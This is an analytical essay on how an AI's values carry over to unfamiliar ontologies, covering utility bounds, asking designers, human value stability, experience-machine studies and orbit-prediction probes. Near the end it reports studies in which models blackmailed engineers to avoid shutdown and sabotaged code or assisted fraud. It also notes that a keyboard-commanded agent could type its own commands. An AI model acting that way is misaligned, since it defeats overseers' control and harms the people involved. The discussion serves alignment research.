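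An agent with bounded utility also becomes nearly indifferent to further gains once it has a lot, which may not fit what people want. Someone who hopes to live forever might reject any limit on the value of a longer life. A bounded function can partly reflect this hope by giving *T* years of life a utility of 1 − e<sup>−*T*/τ</sup>, where τ is a constant, and an endless life a utility of 2. But if τ is 100 years, extending a life from a thousand years to a million adds less than 0.0001 to its utility.

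In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi sets a separate limit for each collection of worlds and moments that a person cares about. If a collection has a weight of 2%, filling all of it with joy achieves 2% of what the person wants. Learning that space contains a hundred times as many stars does not raise that share to 200%.

If designers treated A and B as two such collections, this rule would give a value for *c*. Suppose A has room for at most 1,000 units of diamond and B for at most a million units of the counterpart. Then *x* achieves 1% of what is possible in A and *y* only 0.02% of what is possible in B, so a unit in B is worth a thousandth of a unit in A. This keeps worlds that permit vastly more from dominating the choice. But if the agent valued people instead of diamonds, it would care less about each person the larger their universe was. One participant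 in the debate about unbounded utility accepted this consequence, and another found it counterintuitive.

### Asking the designers

An agent that does not know *c* could average over its possible values, as it might for any other unknown quantity, but the result depends on the unit in which it measures value. Suppose it thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. The average is 0.55, which makes *y* worth 11 units of diamond. *x* is worth 9, so *y* beats *x*. The agent could equally well measure value in units of the counterpart. A unit of diamond is then worth either 10 or 1, with an average of 5.5. On this scale *x* is worth 9 × 5.5 = 49.5 and *y* is worth 20, so *x* beats *y*. The agent's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but each calculation assumes that a different unit keeps its value across the two possibilities, and the agent's evidence does not determine which unit does.

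Asking the designers avoids this problem. If they say *c* is 0.1, *x* is better on both scales, and if they say it is 1, *y* is better on both. The agent therefore expects to gain by asking, whichever scale it uses. But an agent that is certain *c* is zero expects to learn nothing useful. Designers who want an agent to ask must therefore leave *c* open in its value specification and not let it default to zero.

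The method works best if the designers have an opinion, or can form one, and if the agent can wait. Matolcsi similarly recommends that people mostly keep their options open and postpone deciding how much to care about which worlds until they have had time to reflect. Waiting is less useful if the chance to do *x* or *y* is about to disappear. The designers may also have no view about a world with nothing like matter in it. Their decision would then not reveal what they had meant all along, but it would still be better than an accident of the formula.

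The agent also has to find its designers, and a description of them in terms of carbon atoms could fail under different physics, just as the definition of diamond could. It could instead look for whatever caused its own code to exist. This works under any physical laws as long as something wrote the code, but the programmers, their employer and their tools all contributed to it. If the agent lives in a simulation, both the programmers inside it and the people who run it are causes of the code. The programmers might value simulated diamonds as highly as any others, while the people running the simulation might consider them worthless.

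Designers could avoid the search by telling the agent to obey whatever commands arrive through a particular keyboard. As with AIXI's rewards, new physics would not make the signals ambiguous, but the agent could type the commands itself or persuade someone else to type them.

A cautious agent might consult everyone who could plausibly count as a designer and act only if they agreed about *c*, or at least about whether it was above 0.45. If they disagreed, the agent could keep waiting. But if A is the actual world and the diamonds of *x* become harder to make each year, waiting causes losses, and how much loss the agent should accept depends on *c*.

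## How people's values and trained AI systems' values carry over to unfamiliar worlds

The designers whom an agent might consult about *c* have no formula for their own values. Their values came from evolution, upbringing and experience, and seem to have survived the arrival of quantum theory without anyone rewriting them. An AI system whose values came from training rather than a definition might keep its values in the same way.

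### Evolved values and written values

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an AI system designed to have little effect on the world. His proposal assumed that the known laws of physics were correct, and he suspected that most designs for a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals are good for people, had a similar weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in an online forum that he would not hurt people if he discovered that he could violate the laws of physics, and asked why a Friendly AI should do so.

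Armstrong answered that people get their values partly from evolution, and that evolutionary methods tend to find workable solutions even to badly stated problems. A designed utility function depends on formal descriptions, so its values change if the premises of those descriptions change. Armstrong thought designers could perhaps make written values more robust with clever mathematics or by mixing in some evolution.

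Yudkowsky considered evolution the opposite of robust. It is slow, it uses no abstract reasoning, and its products fail in environments that differ enough from the ones that shaped them. Its products also do not inherit its criterion of success. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet none of people's many drives is a drive to spread genes.

Armstrong replied that evolved programs are still less brittle than formal ones. On a computer with corrupted disks, an evolved algorithm will probably work better than a lean formal program. If the builders of an AI system do not understand friendliness, a system that learns by reinforcement has some chance of inferring the right values, while a system given a wrong definition has none. Armstrong also argued that Yudkowsky's altruism would survive a change in the laws of physics, although Yudkowsky has no complete theory of altruism or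 of what a human being is.

Yudkowsky's objection is right about evolution, but kindness may be durable even though natural selection did not "aim" at it. The precedent should still worry designers, because a training process could likewise produce durable values that they did not want.

Armstrong was more concerned about definitions, and asked what would happen when an AI system realized that its definition of "human" was flawed. Another participant thought the definition should refer to a computation, as Kosoy and Appel later proposed for all values. Discoveries in physics might then reveal new things that carry out the computation, but they should not confuse the system.

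Participants also discussed how much harm a flaw would do. One argument was that a Friendly AI does not want to stop being friendly, so a mistaken assumption about physics would not make it look for loopholes. The reply was that even a small error is dangerous in a maximizing agent. Suppose that after a change of ontology, the agent values a tonne of matter at 99 if it supports happy people and at 100 if it supports a crude imitation of them. The agent still values happy people almost as much as the imitations, but it will use every tonne to support imitations.

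### How people avoid the crisis

Armstrong's best evidence was that people's values survive new physics. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, offers an explanation that weakens this evidence. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, high-school physics and some basic psychology of people and pets, and its utility function applies to that model. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one.

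According to Dai, people can learn new physics without their values breaking down because they never replace their everyday model of the world. That model treats the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic. People keep it and their values unchanged, and add rules for using the formulas of physics in certain limited circumstances. For example, an engineer can use relativity to correct a satellite's clock and still think of colleagues as people.

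In people's everyday model of the world, pain is something like a label attached to a person, so nobody has to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Selfishness is also simple, since it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. An AI system that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

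If Dai is right, nobody has translated people's values into modern physics, so those values are not an example of values surviving such a translation. That also limits how far the method can go. Dai doubts it would work in a future where people have unusual kinds of minds, run as huge numbers of copies on strange substrates, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. The everyday model would no longer fit such a future, which is the kind of change that Demski and Garrabrant left open.

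Loss of religious faith is a common example of an ontological crisis that people get through. Dai does not consider it severe, because a model containing gods, oneself, other people and matter changes little when the number of gods is set to zero. A reader pointed out that behaviour could still change a lot. If someone ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, even a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of displeasing God decides between two options. Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the person's other concerns hardly ever affect a choice. If the person then stops believing in God, those other concerns decide everything.

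Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would want a principled method, but evolution assembled their everyday model haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to carry it over. One commenter saw the opposite problem, that too many translations qualify if the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in its original surroundings.

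Another commenter described a personal crisis that began when they realized that the universe has no purpose. After about two weeks of depression, they concluded that they cared about things simply because their genes and brain made them care, and found that this was enough. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Dai's account because the commenter recovered without working out what any of their values meant in terms of physics.

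### Telling people that their lives are simulated

Experimenters cannot change the laws of physics, but they can ask participants to imagine that something unexpected underlies their world. These experiments grew out of a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Most people say no, and many philosophers have concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.

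De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. Participants imagined a visitor telling them that their whole life so far had been a program in an experience machine and asking whether they wanted to be unplugged. The participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Some read nothing about their real life, some read that they were really a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and some read that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

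De Brigard attributed the answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are, and concluded that Nozick's question does not show that people value reality. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025). The bias is well documented. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift.

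But De Brigard's version makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias now favours staying in. In a 2014 study, Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. A small majority of participants said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

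Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that these people might value reality but value pleasure more. Rowland therefore told participants that Boris would be equally happy either way, and almost all chose reality for him. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested another explanation, that people want to keep their relationships. One group considered a machine that would cut them off from everyone they knew. A second group also read that their family and friends had all entered their own machines, so participants would lose contact with them either way.

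| Experiment | Situation | Participants | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original question | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | about 45% |
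| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Machine offered, family and friends stay in reality | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Machine offered, family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's groups were very small. The shares of 54% and 50% are 13 and 12 students out of 24, so the results for the undescribed life and the life in Monaco differ by one student. The margin of error on each figure is about 20 percentage points. The prison result is much clearer, but someone who valued reality highly could still prefer a simulated home to a real cell.

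The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* severely criticizes Rowland's study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection and noted that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference. That is a reasonable defence, but when the two lives are equally happy, even a very slight preference for reality would decide the choice. The study therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but does not show how much.

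The 26-point difference in Weijers's later study suggests that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. Someone who stays in a simulated life for their family seems to use "my family" to mean the people they have actually known, whatever those people are made of. This resembles the rule about local stones, which let an agent keep valuing the stones around it when they turned out to be made of Z. If Chalmers is right that a lifelong simulation contains real objects and can contain a good life, someone who stays is not choosing an illusion.

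Answers to such stories are still weak evidence about what people would do. In Weijers's study of Nozick's original question, 34% of those who refused the machine appeared to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Respondents are also not really about to lose their homes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an advantage, because people may judge more rationally when they are not under emotional pressure. That is plausible if designers want considered judgements, but not if they want to predict how someone would react to the discovery.

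According to Weijers, intuitions come from a fast, unconscious comparison with past experience. When a story is unlike anything a person has lived through, the mind matches it to the closest real experience and adds features that the story does not contain. A person's intuition about a world without solids may therefore mostly be about something more familiar, and this problem should get worse as the imagined world gets stranger.

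Participants also don't have to do the difficult part of the translation, because the machine's world and the real one both contain families, prisons and money, and the stories use the same words for them in both. Participants have to decide how much a simulated friend matters, but they never have to identify a friend from a description of cells or quantum fields. The experiments therefore cover at most the mildest kind of other world, where everyday life is the same and only the substrate differs.

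### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

People can live by an everyday model of the world that contains little physics. An AI system can also predict its world well without having learned the laws behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for simulated planets. The paper compares it to the history of astronomy, in which Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns, but only Newton's laws explained the patterns and also applied to other problems.

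Vafa and colleagues generated orbits from Newton's laws, with random masses, positions and velocities, and recorded where each sun and its planets were at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

Next they trained the same network further on a few examples giving the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A system that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need little further training to predict these forces, because they follow from the masses and the distance, but the network predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network behaved as if it had a collection of separate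 rules of thumb.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They start from a proposed set of true states, such as the possible positions in a board game, and make up many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. They train the system on each data set and look at its answers for new inputs. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no answers, they measure two things:

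- how often the system gives the same answer to two inputs that represent the same state
- how often it gives different answers to two inputs that represent different states

Both measures are necessary. A system that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

In the board game Othello, the systems trained on sequences of moves tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by where the pieces were. This is natural, since the legal moves are what a system needs to predict the next one. But someone might care about a feature of the board that does not affect the next move. The sealed vault had the same difficulty, because its contents did not affect anything the agent would observe.

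*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause of the failure, reports that gravitational forces did not emerge even in a network trained on 20 billion tokens and about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. The results of both papers show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a system has the concept its designers' goal refers to. A procedure that searched the orbit network for "force" might find nothing, or several conflicting candidates. Both papers study networks trained on narrow data, so they do not imply that current general-purpose models, which were trained on physics textbooks and can state and apply Newton's law, are ignorant of physics.

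A trained system that works by rules of thumb may never have a sudden ontological crisis, because it has no single ontology to replace. But its values could be as inconsistent as its rules for gravity, with a different standard for each kind of task. It might also adapt badly to new physical laws. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, an agent that used Newton's formula would have to change one exponent, while an agent with separate rules for different orbits might have to relearn them all.

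### Trained values in new situations

Researchers have more direct evidence about whether values carry over to situations that training did not cover. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models.

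Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented situations that resembled a blackmail test reduced its rate of blackmail almost to zero. But this improvement carried over only partly to situations far from its training, where the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Another method trained the model on "difficult advice", examples in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises them. The test was quite different because it put the model itself in the dilemma, but this training still cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero in the older models that Kutasov and colleagues used. It also improved results on a separate automated assessment. A third method used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and stories about AI systems that behave well. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, this combination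 could reduce misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, it provides reasons, which a definition of diamond does not. The definition from 1900 could not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, but someone who knew why the designers wanted diamonds could often work out the answer. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may likewise have a basis for judging a new case that matches none of its examples. The results fit this explanation, though the advice may also have helped simply because it covered a wider range of problems.

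*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in new test scenarios. This counts against the hope that values are robust merely because a system learned them. It is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

All of these studies test unfamiliar situations, not unfamiliar physics. Their fictional engineers live in a world of offices and computers, where a model that understands English can already recognize a person. A model could fail there because it gave too little weight to the engineer's welfare, or because it gave it enough weight but reasoned badly, but not because it couldn't tell which part of the world was the engineer.

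A closer test would describe a world only at its lowest level. For example, experimenters might give the model the rules and state of an unfamiliar grid of cells, in which certain patterns carry out the same computations as a human mind. They could then assign a task that would destroy those patterns and check whether the model identified them and left them alone. The prompt should not include a sentence such as "the people in this world are patterns of cells", because that would give the model the translation it was supposed to find.
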